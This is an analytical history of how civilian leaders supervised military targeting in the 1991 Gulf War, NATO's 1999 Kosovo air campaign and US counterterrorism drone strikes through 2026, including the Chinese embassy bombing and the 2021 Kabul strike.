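Schwarzkopf thought the Scuds were too inaccurate to have any military value. He says hunting them prolonged the air campaign by diverting aircraft from their planned targets, but he gives no figure for the delay. Rowen, who wanted the Scuds stopped, concedes that the aircraft probably never destroyed a mobile launcher.

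The diversion failed as a bombing effort. But its purpose was to persuade the Israeli government that the Americans were doing everything possible, and Israel stayed out of the war. The diversion may have contributed to that outcome, but so did other things, including the Patriot missiles that the United States sent to Israel, and we can't know how much difference the diversion made.

The disagreement came more from how responsibilities were divided than from anyone's incompetence. Rowen points out that Israel lay outside Central Command's area of responsibility and played no part in Schwarzkopf's plan to free Kuwait, so it was hard to get his attention for it. Leaving him to concentrate on his mission also gave him little reason to consider something the president cared about greatly.

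Schwarzkopf calls this the only time in the war when he received operational instructions from Washington, but his interview suggests otherwise. Powell called to complain that each cruise missile cost two million dollars, and Schwarzkopf cut back their use. He also knew that Washington would probably refuse a Marine landing on the Kuwaiti coast, though he opposed one himself. These calls came through Powell, and Schwarzkopf often says only "Washington", so it is unclear whether a civilian or another general wanted something.

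### Baghdad after the Al Firdos bunker

That ambiguity matters most for Baghdad. On February 13, American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker, which planners had listed as a command post, and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. Attacks on central Baghdad then fell sharply.

Schwarzkopf attributes the change to "a political initiative in Washington" prompted by concern about civilian deaths. He says that his headquarters judged it could cut back without harming the campaign, offered to do so, and was told "Fine, do it!" He does not name the person who raised the matter. Histories of the air war generally describe a review run by the two generals, in which Powell questioned the Baghdad targets and Schwarzkopf approved them. On that evidence, civilian leaders' concern started the review, but officers designed and ran it, and Bush and Cheney did not take over the target list.

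Commanders in the air war against North Vietnam had also turned a general political concern into tighter limits than the White House had written. In the Gulf War, the limits probably did little harm. Schwarzkopf says the aircraft were by then returning to targets they had already hit several times. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, one of the main air planners, believed that more bombing would have put much greater strain on the regime. Schwarzkopf replies that even then, Iraq would not have left Kuwait without a ground attack.

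### Stopping after a hundred hours

Bush and Cheney wanted the ground attack to start sooner than Schwarzkopf did. Schwarzkopf moved the date back twice, partly because of the weather, and when he raised a further delay, he and Powell shouted at each other over the telephone. About half an hour later the forecast improved and Schwarzkopf withdrew the request. Bush and Cheney had pushed him hard on the date but had not ordered him to attack before he was ready.

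The end came much faster. On the afternoon of February 27 Powell called Schwarzkopf, who expected to finish encircling the Iraqis by the end of the next day. Powell asked whether he could stop in the morning instead. Schwarzkopf thought briefly and agreed, because he had achieved his military objectives and more people would die in another day of fighting. That evening Powell called from the White House to propose stopping at midnight Washington time, eight in the morning in Riyadh, which would make it a hundred-hour war. Schwarzkopf agreed after checking with his commanders.

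Bush's advisers and Schwarzkopf each later thought the other had decided to end the war. The advisers told Frontline they had stopped because Schwarzkopf reported success. Schwarzkopf says they presented the decision to him as settled, and that ending a war is "one hundred percent a political decision." He had been asked only whether he objected. A general can answer that question by saying what he can accept, without establishing whether the Republican Guard has been destroyed.

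Schwarzkopf could not have answered that question well because, as he admits, the picture in his headquarters was unclear. His strongest force, the Army's VII Corps, had moved so slowly that he went to bed believing its front line was well forward and found the next morning that it was far back. He warned Powell that television would show Iraqi tanks crossing the river intact, and Powell told him the White House had acknowledged the message. Rowen thinks another day of fighting would have destroyed or captured most of the Guard units there. Schwarzkopf says the difference was about eight hours and would have changed nothing afterwards, though he also says that Iraqi troops were massed against the river with few bridges to cross.

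### Safwan

Schwarzkopf met the Iraqi generals on March 3 at Safwan, an airstrip in southern Iraq, to settle the terms of the ceasefire. He had thought carefully about how the meeting should look. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that rows of American tanks and helicopters lined the route, but that he told his soldiers not to search the Iraqis in front of the cameras.

He had much less help deciding what the meeting should achieve. Asked whether Washington gave him guidance, he answers, "Fundamentally, no." He drafted his own terms of reference and sent them to Washington, which returned them unchanged. They covered the return of prisoners and a line to keep the two armies from clashing by accident. White House officials apparently said afterwards that he had refused their advice, a claim he calls a lie.

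After Schwarzkopf banned Iraqi military aircraft from flying, an Iraqi officer asked to use helicopters for official travel because bombing had wrecked roads and bridges. Schwarzkopf thought this reasonable and agreed. The Iraqi army then used helicopters to crush uprisings that had broken out around Basra. Schwarzkopf at first said the Iraqis had tricked him, but later decided that they had asked in good faith and exploited the permission afterwards.

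A civilian official at the Safwan talks might have asked what the helicopters could do to the rebels, whom Bush had encouraged in February when he called on Iraqis to overthrow Saddam. Nobody had told Schwarzkopf that this political question was his to consider. Bush could still have withdrawn the permission once the attacks began, because American aircraft controlled the sky. He did not, and according to Rowen the administration feared that a collapse in Baghdad would draw in Iran and Turkey. Better guidance for Schwarzkopf would have made the choice explicit, but the rebels might have been defeated anyway.

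### How much deference there was

Gordon and Trainor's book *The Generals' War* (1995) challenges the popular account by criticizing how the military ran the war. In the Miller Center's *Richard B. Cheney Oral History*, Cheney remembers it as fairly critical of Powell and of the way the war ended. Gordon and Trainor argue that Iraqi troops fought so poorly at Khafji, a Saudi town they seized in late January and soon lost, that the commanders should have expected the Marines to break through quickly. The plan was still based on a slow fight in Kuwait. When the Marines advanced fast, they drove the Iraqis north before the western sweep could cut them off. Schwarzkopf answers that Khafji was a hard fight and that the Republican Guard had not taken part.

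If Gordon and Trainor are right, the officers made one of the war's most important mistakes on a military matter, without civilian interference. Closer monitoring might not have caught it. Cheney had weeks in October to set up a second staff and compare plans, but only four days during the ground war, when most of what he knew came from the officers whose assumptions were wrong.

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen argues that civilian leaders were far more active before and during the war than legend has it, and that their real failure was to leave so much of its ending to the generals. The record supports both points, though Bush did decide when to stop. He and his advisers monitored the start of the war more carefully than its end, although the end raised more of the questions that only they could answer. Trainor wrote in *Gulf War I* (2009) that Americans would go on fighting and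 dying in the region because of events the war had set in motion.

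## Approving targets among allies: Kosovo, 1999

On March 24, 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, stop his forces' attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. Nineteen governments shared the decision to use force, whereas the important orders in the Gulf War had come from one capital. The United States supplied 700 of the 1,055 aircraft, according to RAND's *Operation Allied Force*, and relied on European airfields and airspace.

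Milosevic gave in after 78 days. In the Pentagon's official review of the campaign, Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the allies had flown more than 38,000 combat sorties, lost two aircraft to enemy fire and had no deaths in combat (Cohen and Shelton 2000). NATO got what it asked for, so the debate over supervision is mostly about whether it could have done so sooner and with less destruction.

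During the campaign, an Air Force general complained that 19 architects were revising the blueprint every day before anyone could drive a nail. Complaints like this helped spread the false belief that every NATO member voted on every target.

### What the 19 governments decided

Every NATO member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a RAND study for the Air Force, explains that the council authorized the bombing in phases. On January 30 the council gave Javier Solana, NATO's secretary general, authority to start the first phase, against air defenses and some command posts. He did so on March 24. Three days later the council approved a second phase, which added the bridges, railways and depots that supported Serb forces.

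The council never formally approved the third phase, which covered military targets throughout Yugoslavia, but Lambeth thinks it had given tacit approval by March 30. At a summit in late April, NATO's leaders added military industry, propaganda media and other strategic targets.

Only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual targets. All three claimed the right to examine any target that was highly significant politically or close enough to civilians to put them at serious risk, and France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro, Serbia's partner republic. The other 16 governments voted only on new categories of target. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), gives a slightly different account. It lists NATO's council among the bodies that often reviewed individual targets, but it doesn't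 describe 19 votes on each one.

NATO's council takes no formal votes. Members debate a proposal for a set time, and it passes if nobody objects. Greece opposed the war but did not object to the proposals, and it gave logistical help.

According to *How to Kill a Military Career*, the US president or someone he had chosen approved each day's list of targets, and the European governments had no comparable system. Much of the review that American officers blamed on the alliance was therefore done by their own government.

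### The route of a single target

A proposed target, such as a fuel depot near Belgrade, went through these stages:

1. Analysts at an American intelligence center in Molesworth, England, assembled the photographs and reports.
2. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and the US European Command in Germany judged its military value and the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers checked it against the laws of war.
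3. A joint board examined the file and sent it to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who commanded the American task force.
4. Ellis passed his recommendation to General Wesley Clark, who reviewed every target himself.
5. If the depot was in downtown Belgrade or Montenegro, or an attack was likely to do a lot of harm to civilians, political leaders had to approve it too.
6. Ellis then had planners at Ramstein air base or on the Sixth Fleet's command ship choose the exact aim points and weapons.

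Governments sometimes withdrew their approval of a target when the aircraft were already on their way. Planners also put targets on the daily flying schedule before approval had arrived and removed them at the last minute if it didn't come. Ellis disliked this because an unapproved target could stay on the schedule by mistake.

### How many targets waited, and for how long

The available figures come mainly from Lambeth and from GAO, which used a count by the Center for Naval Analyses.

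| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Targets approved before the first strike | About 50 |
| Targets approved by the end of the first week | 100 |
| Fixed targets the commanding general approved during the campaign | 778 |
| Of these, targets that also needed higher approval | 495 (64 percent) |
| Time that higher review often added | 2 weeks |
| Targets still waiting when the bombing ended | More than 150 |

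Neither source gives the number of targets that governments refused, perhaps because a government that disliked a target could leave the request unanswered. The figures give this guess some support. If the 495 requests had arrived evenly over 78 days, at about six a day, a two-week wait would have left roughly 90 pending at any time, but more than 150 were pending at the end. Planners may have submitted many new targets late in the campaign, or governments may have left some requests unanswered to avoid refusing them openly.

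Two weeks is much shorter than the ten months Johnson took to approve strikes on North Vietnam's oil tanks, but it was almost a fifth of the Kosovo war. NATO officials also said that crews aborted up to half of the proposed strike missions in the first week. Weather stopped many of these missions, and allied refusals stopped others.

Control loosened as the campaign went on. After the first week the council let Clark attack air defenses, command posts, troops in the field and supply sources without asking again. The commanding general later received authority over mobile targets, and over fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties.

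This relieved one shortage but exposed another, of targets worth bombing. Clark told his staff to find 5,000 targets. They persuaded him that Serbia did not have that many, so he asked for 2,000, a goal some planners mocked as "T2K." According to Lambeth, planners sometimes chose an aim point mainly because it was a safe distance from houses. Approving targets one by one had encouraged officers to think in terms of lists, and they still lacked a plan when the list grew longer.

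### The strikes that most allies did not see

American planners ran their own targeting process alongside NATO's. The US European Command, rather than NATO, assigned missions to B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and to cruise missiles. The Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of these sorties from the allies, partly because it feared leaks. European governments could review only the targets that met the tests for political significance or danger to civilians.

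The secrecy made flying harder, as American aircraft sometimes appeared without warning on the screens of NATO's airborne radar crews. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign under Clark and Ellis, said he constantly had to ask allied leaders to trust him about what the American aircraft would do.

The fear of leaks had some basis. In mid-April, cruise missiles hit two Interior Ministry buildings in Belgrade that were empty but had been full of employees a day earlier. Clark said after the war that at least one ally, which he did not name, had passed targeting information to Yugoslav officials. Each extra government that sees a target might warn the enemy as well as object to the strike.

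### Clark, Short and the daily video conference

Clark answered to the secretary of defense as commander of US forces in Europe, and to Solana and the council as NATO's supreme commander. *How to Kill a Military Career* presents him as one agent with two principals, the United States and the alliance it belonged to.

Clark wanted to act more forcefully in the Balkans than the Pentagon did. While commanding the peacekeeping troops in Bosnia, he had told officers to push the limits but not to write the strategy down, because it would be "dead" once it circulated. Feaver would call that shirking, even though Solana agreed with Clark. When the bombing began, Washington started approving Clark's targets daily. This fits Feaver's prediction that distrust leads to closer monitoring, but a president might supervise any general more closely once bombs were falling.

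Clark also asked for Apache attack helicopters. The White House took a week to approve the deployment, the Pentagon took another three weeks to carry it out, and Clark never received permission to use them. After the war, the Pentagon brought him home early and he retired. Although he had won, he had spent two years pressing for things his stronger principal did not want.

Clark supervised his own subordinates just as closely. Lambeth counts 94 high-level video conferences during the campaign. People who took part or later watched the tapes described Clark opening a binder, calling out a target number and asking detailed questions about it, such as whether a building was an apartment block or whether the bomb could land 100 feet to one side. Sometimes he called off attacks already under way. Short would slump in his chair. General John Jumper, the senior American airman in Europe, then usually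 worked out a compromise with Clark and Short in private.

Some of those present could not tell whether Clark was passing on political limits or using them to get his way. Short could not easily check, because it was Clark who dealt with the governments. Clark later wrote that he had gone further into the details than he would have liked because attacks on Serb ground forces were not working well enough. He could instead have followed the example of his predecessor, General George Joulwan, who left daily operations to the admiral in Naples and concentrated on the diplomacy when NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995.

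The main quarrel was over what to bomb. Clark gave priority to the Serb troops in Kosovo because they were driving people out of their homes. Short thought attacking them was mostly wasted effort. NATO had ruled out a ground invasion, so the troops had no need to gather in the open, and they could hide their vehicles. One official told GAO that destroying a single tank could easily take 15 sorties. In one conference Short called the special police headquarters in Belgrade the jewel in the crown, while Clark preferred sending bombers over Kosovo. When Short said they had different jewelers, Clark replied that his outranked Short's.

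Lambeth, who generally sympathizes with Short, agrees that most sorties against the troops accomplished little, but he thinks NATO had to attack the forces committing the crimes it had promised to stop. Whoever was right, the dispute was between two generals, and civilians are not to blame for how Clark settled it.

### Short's case against gradual escalation

Short wanted to hit Belgrade's power plants and government ministries hard from the first night. Instead he received about 90 targets, many of them air defenses, and was told that the bombing would last two or three nights because that was all Washington and some allies could stand. He came to suspect that Milosevic had privately agreed to surrender after a token attack.

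Short, the NATO air commander, objected, much as the Joint Chiefs had over North Vietnam, that a slow start let Milosevic conclude he could sit out the bombing and gave his army time to scatter. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short complained that people without military training had picked the wrong targets. He called the result "victory by happenstance more than victory by design."

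Approving targets piecemeal also made some strikes less effective. One official described a plan to shut down an oil refinery by hitting several points at once. Reviewers approved only some of them, so part of the refinery could still operate after the strike. Reviewers who consider each target separately can reasonably reject one without seeing that this defeats the purpose of hitting the others.

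Some senior officials told GAO that the campaign lasted two or three times longer than it would have without the political limits, which implies a war of 26 to 39 days without them. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from people whose advice had been overruled and depends on a guess about Milosevic's thinking. Lambeth gives the bombing the main credit for his surrender, but also mentions the loss of Russian support, his indictment for war crimes and the growing prospect of a ground invasion. Heavier bombing in March would not necessarily have made those happen sooner.

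Inadequate preparation, as well as review, caused the slow start. NATO had expected a campaign of a few days, so it had no smooth system for finding and checking targets until late April. Ellis's task force had begun without a proper intelligence or planning section. Even if the governments had approved every request on the day it arrived, commanders would have lacked a coherent plan for the second week.

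### Whether review kept the alliance together

The usual reply to Short is that the allies would never have agreed to the campaign he wanted. Some senior American officials told GAO that they doubted the bombing would have begun if certain allies had expected it to last almost three months. Germany, Greece and Italy each called for a pause at some point. In one member country, a party threatened to leave the governing coalition if NATO sent ground troops. Cohen and Shelton say that NATO reserved sensitive targets for political approval so that governments would know about them beforehand, and that this helped hold the alliance together.

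Supervision had a different purpose in Kosovo than in Feaver's model, where civilians watch to find out what the general is doing. If a government joins a war only on condition that it can refuse some targets, its review may be worth having even when the general is entirely trustworthy.

But this argument is weaker than it seems, because only three governments reviewed individual targets, and two of them, the United States and Britain, were among the campaign's strongest supporters. The governments most likely to break away had a say only over the campaign's phases and categories of targets. Target review could still have kept them from leaving by preventing civilian deaths that would have turned their voters against the war. Lambeth writes that errant attacks killed no more than 500 civilians in a campaign that used some 28,000 bombs and missiles, though this was partly because the weapons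 were accurate.

The allies also stayed together because they feared what failure would do to NATO, and because Milosevic expelled so many people from Kosovo that it became hard for any government to argue for stopping. Lambeth thinks he might have threatened the alliance's long-term survival if he had merely waited. The allies accepted a much wider list of targets in April without splitting, which could mean that they would have accepted more in March, or equally that they needed those four weeks to be persuaded.

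### The Chinese embassy

On May 7 an American B-2 bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that handled arms. Cohen and Shelton call the headquarters a legitimate target but say the technique used to locate it was severely flawed. None of the databases that officers used to check targets had the embassy's correct location, and reviewers missed the mistake at every stage.

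The CIA had proposed the target. In July 1999 its director, George Tenet, told a congressional committee that an officer had estimated the building's position by comparing street numbers on nearby parallel roads, a method unsuited to aiming bombs. The Chinese embassy had moved to that site in 1996, but nobody had put the new address into the targeting databases. American officials had visited the embassy there, as Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering admitted when he went to Beijing to explain the bombing.

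Several layers of review make an error less likely only if the layers can fail separately. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of catching a given mistake. If they work independently, all five will miss it about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If all five look the building up in the same faulty database, they will miss the mistake every time, and so will a sixth reviewer who uses that database.

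The reviewers had become very good at estimating how far glass would fly from a given bomb and how many people lived nearby, and the lawyers could judge whether an arms agency was a lawful target. All of this work assumed that the coordinates were right. A diplomat who had been to a reception at the embassy could have corrected the coordinates, even without knowing anything about bombing.

Afterwards the Pentagon arranged to update its lists of buildings that aircraft must not hit faster, and agencies agreed to report whenever an embassy moved. These changes should prevent the same accident, but they do less to guard against other errors in a source that everyone consults.

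### Limits that governments put on their own troops

A government that sends forces to an allied operation can restrain them by telling them what they may not do, without reviewing the commander's decisions. Officers call such a restriction a national caveat. NATO's treaty does not oblige members to contribute to a mission they chose not to block, so a government can contribute on its own terms. Allies already did something similar during the bombing of Yugoslavia, when they refused to attack some targets themselves but let others attack them, and refused to let anyone attack some targets from their soil.

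The practice became more visible in the ground operation. In June 1999, Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO's peacekeepers. Clark told the peacekeepers' British commander, Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, to block the runway. Jackson refused, London supported him, and Clark could not force him to.

In Afghanistan, where NATO took command of the international force in 2003, caveats constantly caused friction. Germany kept most of its soldiers in the north, which was calmer than the south for much of the war, and let them help elsewhere only in limited circumstances. In *Comparing Caveats* (2012), Stephen Saideman and David Auerswald argued that coalition governments tended to impose tighter limits because several parties had to agree on the mission, while limits set by a president or a single-party government depended largely on the leader's views.

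A clear caveat is easier for a commander to plan around than target review because it is known beforehand. An officer can plan for a battalion that may not leave its province, whereas Short could not plan around a refinery that was half approved. But some governments did not declare all their caveats, and a commander might learn of one only when asking a unit for help in a fight. Countries that sent troops with few restrictions also took on more of the work and danger, including Canada, whose soldiers fought around Kandahar in the south.

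## Deciding who may approve a counterterrorism strike

Most of the targets that governments reviewed during the Kosovo war were buildings, which don't move during a review. A counterterrorism strike outside a declared war zone usually targets a person, whom drone operators may see for an hour and then lose. The United States has killed people in such strikes in Yemen, Pakistan, Somalia and elsewhere since 2002, and presidents have repeatedly changed the rules on who may approve them.

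An official may approve a campaign in a country, a name for a target list, or a particular missile launch. Press accounts often call all of these "approving a strike," which makes it hard to tell how much a president decided.

### From Bush to Obama's 2013 rules

The CIA carried out the first American drone strike in Yemen in 2002, under George W. Bush. Press reports in 2008 described a secret order that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had signed in 2004. It let special operations forces attack al-Qaeda in more than a dozen countries, and the required approval varied by country. Rumsfeld could approve an attack in Somalia, but one in Pakistan or Syria needed the president's approval. The Bush administration published no standard for how certain officials had to be before approving a strike.

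*Presidential Policy Guidance* (Siemion, 2017) reports that strikes rose steeply in Barack Obama's first term. A leaked military study, summarized in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, found that each strike in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed the consent of seven decision makers, including the president. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved group, and a single objection stopped the strike. The president took an average of 58 days to approve a target, and forces then had 60 days to act.

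Obama put his rules in writing in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). They covered places outside the United States and outside "areas of active hostilities," a label the president could give to a war zone such as Afghanistan. A proposal to kill a named person went through these steps:

1. The agency that would carry out the strike wrote a profile of the person, including gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and its lawyers checked that he was a lawful target.
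2. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote its own assessment, and counterterrorism officials from several departments reviewed the file.
3. The deputy heads of eight departments and agencies considered whether he posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and how killing him would affect US interests in the region.
4. If the heads of those bodies all agreed, the head of the proposing agency could approve the name after informing the president, but could not delegate that decision.
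5. If they disagreed, or if the person was American, the president decided.

Obama had to approve the plan for each country and any disputed name, but not every name. The people conducting the strike still had to be nearly certain that the target was there and that no noncombatant would be hurt. They also had to judge that capturing him was not feasible. An agency that wanted to depart from its plan because an opportunity was fleeting had to ask the president. In a public summary, the White House said the rules would "formalize and strengthen" a rigorous process, and that the country would uphold its laws and values while it fought.

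### Three rewrites in eight years

Donald Trump replaced Obama's rules with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now proposed "operating principles" for anything from one operation to a persistent campaign. Each proposal set the level at which officers could approve a strike. The president had to approve operating principles for a group that no earlier proposal covered, but officials below him could approve the rest. The stated reason was that the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had spread, so department heads needed more power to act against them.

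The new rules still required near certainty that no noncombatant would be hurt. The government blacked out the standard for the target's presence, but Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* reports that it fell from near certainty to reasonable certainty. Trump also stopped requiring that each target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. It was enough for the target's group to pose such a threat or be engaged in hostilities with the United States. According to Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules*, he reportedly approved still looser rules for Somalia. He also extended Obama's deadline for a first report from 48 hours after a strike to 14 days after an operation or a whole campaign.

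When Joe Biden took office in January 2021, he suspended Trump's rules and issued interim guidance that moved decisions back to the White House (The Intercept, 2021). The permanent policy came in October 2022, after a review across departments that the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2022) calls extensive.

The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* gave Biden more to decide than Obama's policy had given the president, though commentators often describe it as a return to that policy. Biden had to approve every target by name, even when all his advisers agreed. An approval lasted until the next annual review, so agencies did not need to ask him before each strike. They did need near certainty that the person belonged to an approved group and that no noncombatant would be hurt. According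 to the memorandum, review was meant to keep strikes lawful and in line with American values and wider security aims.

Biden exempted a large category of strikes from these rules, those in defense of American personnel or of foreign partners who were under attack or about to be. In Somalia, the regional command usually authorized such strikes itself.

### The rules now in force

Trump rescinded Biden's policy on January 30, 2025 and brought back his own 2017 rules. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that those rules have governed counterterrorism strikes since then. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive widening US Africa Command's authority, which allowed senior officers to strike designated targets without White House approval, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*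 (2025). Hegseth publicly confirmed the press reports. A senior defense official told CBS News that the change could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. It was unclear whether other regional commands had received the same directive.

| Policy | Who decides | Certainty about the target | Certainty that no civilian will be hurt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
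| Obama, 2013 | Agency head if all principals agree, otherwise the president | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2017 | Level set in each approved plan | Reportedly reasonable certainty | Near certainty, with exceptions |
| Biden, 2021 | White House | Not published | Not published |
| Biden, 2022 | The president, for every name | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| Trump, 2025 | As in 2017, with wider authority for Africa Command | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

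Less is public about who approved targets in the larger campaigns of 2025 and 2026. According to the White House's 2026 report, Trump directed the strikes on the Houthis in Yemen and on three Iranian nuclear sites, and ordered the strikes on suspected drug boats that began in September 2025. The report does not identify who chose the individual targets. The first boat strike left two survivors, and a second missile killed them. The White House later said that Hegseth had authorized Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and that Bradley had ordered the second one.

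During the 2026 war with Iran, Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement." *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) contrasts this remark with how commanders adapt standing rules for each mission. The remark shows his attitude but not who approved a given target.

### Why strike counts cannot settle the matter

Somalia has the most complete figures.

| Year | US strikes in Somalia | Rules in force |
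| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 63 | Trump, 2017 |
| 2023 | 18 (against al-Shabaab only) | Biden, 2022 |
| 2024 | 10 | Biden, 2022 |
| 2025 | 124 | Trump, 2025 |
| 2026, to June | 68 | Trump, 2025 |

Africa Command gave DeCamp (2026) the total for 2025. New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) lists 126 operations for that year. The figure for 2026 comes from *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). By July, Long War Journal had counted at least 207 strikes in Trump's second term, or more than 11 a month, compared with 48 in Biden's four years, or one a month (*US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab*, 2026).

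Africa Command attributes some of this rise to the new authority. Its spokeswoman confirmed that the directive corresponded with the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia*. General Michael Langley, then head of Africa Command, told the Senate that the wider authority gave him "the capability to hit them harder."

But the war in Somalia changed at the same time. According to *The Escalation of U.S. Airstrikes in Somalia* (2025), al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, launched an offensive in 2025 that reversed some of the government's gains. A US official estimated that the Islamic State's Somali branch had grown from about 500 fighters to 1,600. Puntland's regional government was attacking that branch on the ground, and 22 of the first 38 American strikes of the year hit it. A president with Biden's rules might also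 have approved more strikes in those conditions, though probably not ten times as many.

The counts also include strikes that the new rules did not affect. Africa Command labeled at least seven of those 22 strikes as defense of partner forces, and such strikes had not needed the president's approval under Biden either. In any case, a president who wants more strikes will tend to both loosen the rules and ask for more strikes.

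Trump's first term is a useful check because the order of events is clearer. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that drone strikes rose from one every 5.4 days under Obama to about one a day in Trump's first three months, well before he issued his new rules. Those rules therefore cannot have caused the increase. Delegation may still have caused it, since in the same months Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's rules by declaring them areas of active hostilities.

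Some strikes may not be in any count. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) discusses reports of new American drone strikes in Yemen that officials have denied.

### What is known about civilian deaths

In July 2016 Obama's director of national intelligence released figures for 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015. He estimated that they had killed between 64 and 116 noncombatants, and acknowledged that outside groups' estimates ran from just over 200 to just over 900. The official estimate works out to between 0.14 and 0.25 deaths per strike, and the outside estimates to between about 0.4 and 1.9. Any later president could look better or worse than Obama, depending on which estimates a reader chose.

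In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) examined this disagreement for Pakistan and found that the government's civilian casualty figures differed significantly from nearly every other estimate, including one in a United Nations report. These estimates depend heavily on the definition of a civilian. Under the laws of war, the attacker must show that a person was a combatant, so someone whose identity is in doubt should count as a civilian. Counting unidentified men near a known militant as militants produces a much lower civilian toll for the same strike.

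Lewis and Vavrichek also questioned whether drones are inherently precise. They thought strikes in Pakistan had probably weakened militant networks in the short term, but that civilian deaths could undo the gain by angering people into joining or supporting the militants. Governments facing public anger over the deaths could also restrict later operations. If so, a rule that prevents civilian deaths may help the campaign as well as protect the president's reputation.

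There is less to compare for the current period because Africa Command stopped giving estimates of how many people its strikes killed in the spring of 2025. It called the halt temporary, but Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* still reported it in February 2026. The few estimates from before the halt cover eight early strikes on al-Shabaab, which killed an average of 1.4 militants each, compared with 4.2 in 2024 and 6.1 in 2023. Strikes in those months were therefore more frequent but not larger. These estimates don't measure civilian deaths.

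Even with good figures, it would be hard to tell whether the approval level affected civilian deaths, because presidents changed the standard of certainty and the choice of targets at the same time. The risk to civilians also differs between an attack on a senior leader in a house and an attack on fighters in a cave.

### The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021

On August 26, 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. Three days after the bombing, American drones followed a white Corolla around the city for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The officers watching him thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. When he parked at home,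 they fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

The commander of the strike cell, the team that watched the video and directed the drones, approved the strike. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, later said that the commander had reasonable certainty that the car was an imminent threat and acted under the rules for self-defense. Biden had moved decisions on other strikes to the White House, but the commander did not need its approval for this one.

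Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November that he had found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the team thought it was following a bomber, ordinary errands looked like preparations. The video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought a viewer who wasn't looking for a child would have missed it.

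A more senior approver would probably have missed it too, because he would have received the strike cell's account, with the same mistaken belief about the car. Successive reviewers of the target that turned out to be the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had similarly relied on the same databases. Senior officers also failed to find the mistake in the more than two weeks after the strike, when they were under no time pressure. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike" on September 1. The Pentagon admitted the error on September 17, a week after *New York Times* reporters had traced Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews. In Feaver's terms, the reporters acted as a fire alarm, catching an error that the chain of command had missed.

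The standard for approving the strike would have mattered more than the approver's rank. Under Biden's 2022 rules for planned strikes, the team would have needed the name of an approved target, and nobody in the strike cell knew who the driver was. But such a rule would also stop a team from attacking a real bomber whose name it did not know, so presidents have exempted self-defense. Said recommended a remedy that avoids this problem, a "red team" inside the strike cell whose job is to argue against the prevailing view while there is still time to hold fire.

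In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody. This is defensible, since Said found no misconduct. But an officer who expects punishment only for disobedience would not have learned from the decision to be more careful about civilians.

### Speed, political risk and trust

Presidents who delegate gain speed but accept more political risk. Obama and Biden made officials consider how a killing would affect relations with other governments, and required near certainty about whom they were killing. Trump accepted more risk of a mistake and gave field commanders latitude to act within the approved principles, according to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. Approving names beforehand eases this tradeoff, because officials have already debated whether to kill someone by the time a drone finds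 him, but it does not help against people whose names are unknown.

Easier monitoring, one of Feaver's two reasons for civilian leaders to watch the military more closely, does not explain these changes. Drone video was available to every president from Bush onward, and monitoring did not become harder in 2017 or 2025, when Trump delegated strike approval.

Distrust explains more, if we allow that the gap between civilian and military preferences can close because either side changes. Langley led Africa Command under both Biden and Trump, so the change in early 2025 was not a response to a new general. Trump wanted more strikes than Biden, and Langley welcomed the authority to carry them out, so the White House had less to check. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is partly circular, as it was for the 1990s.

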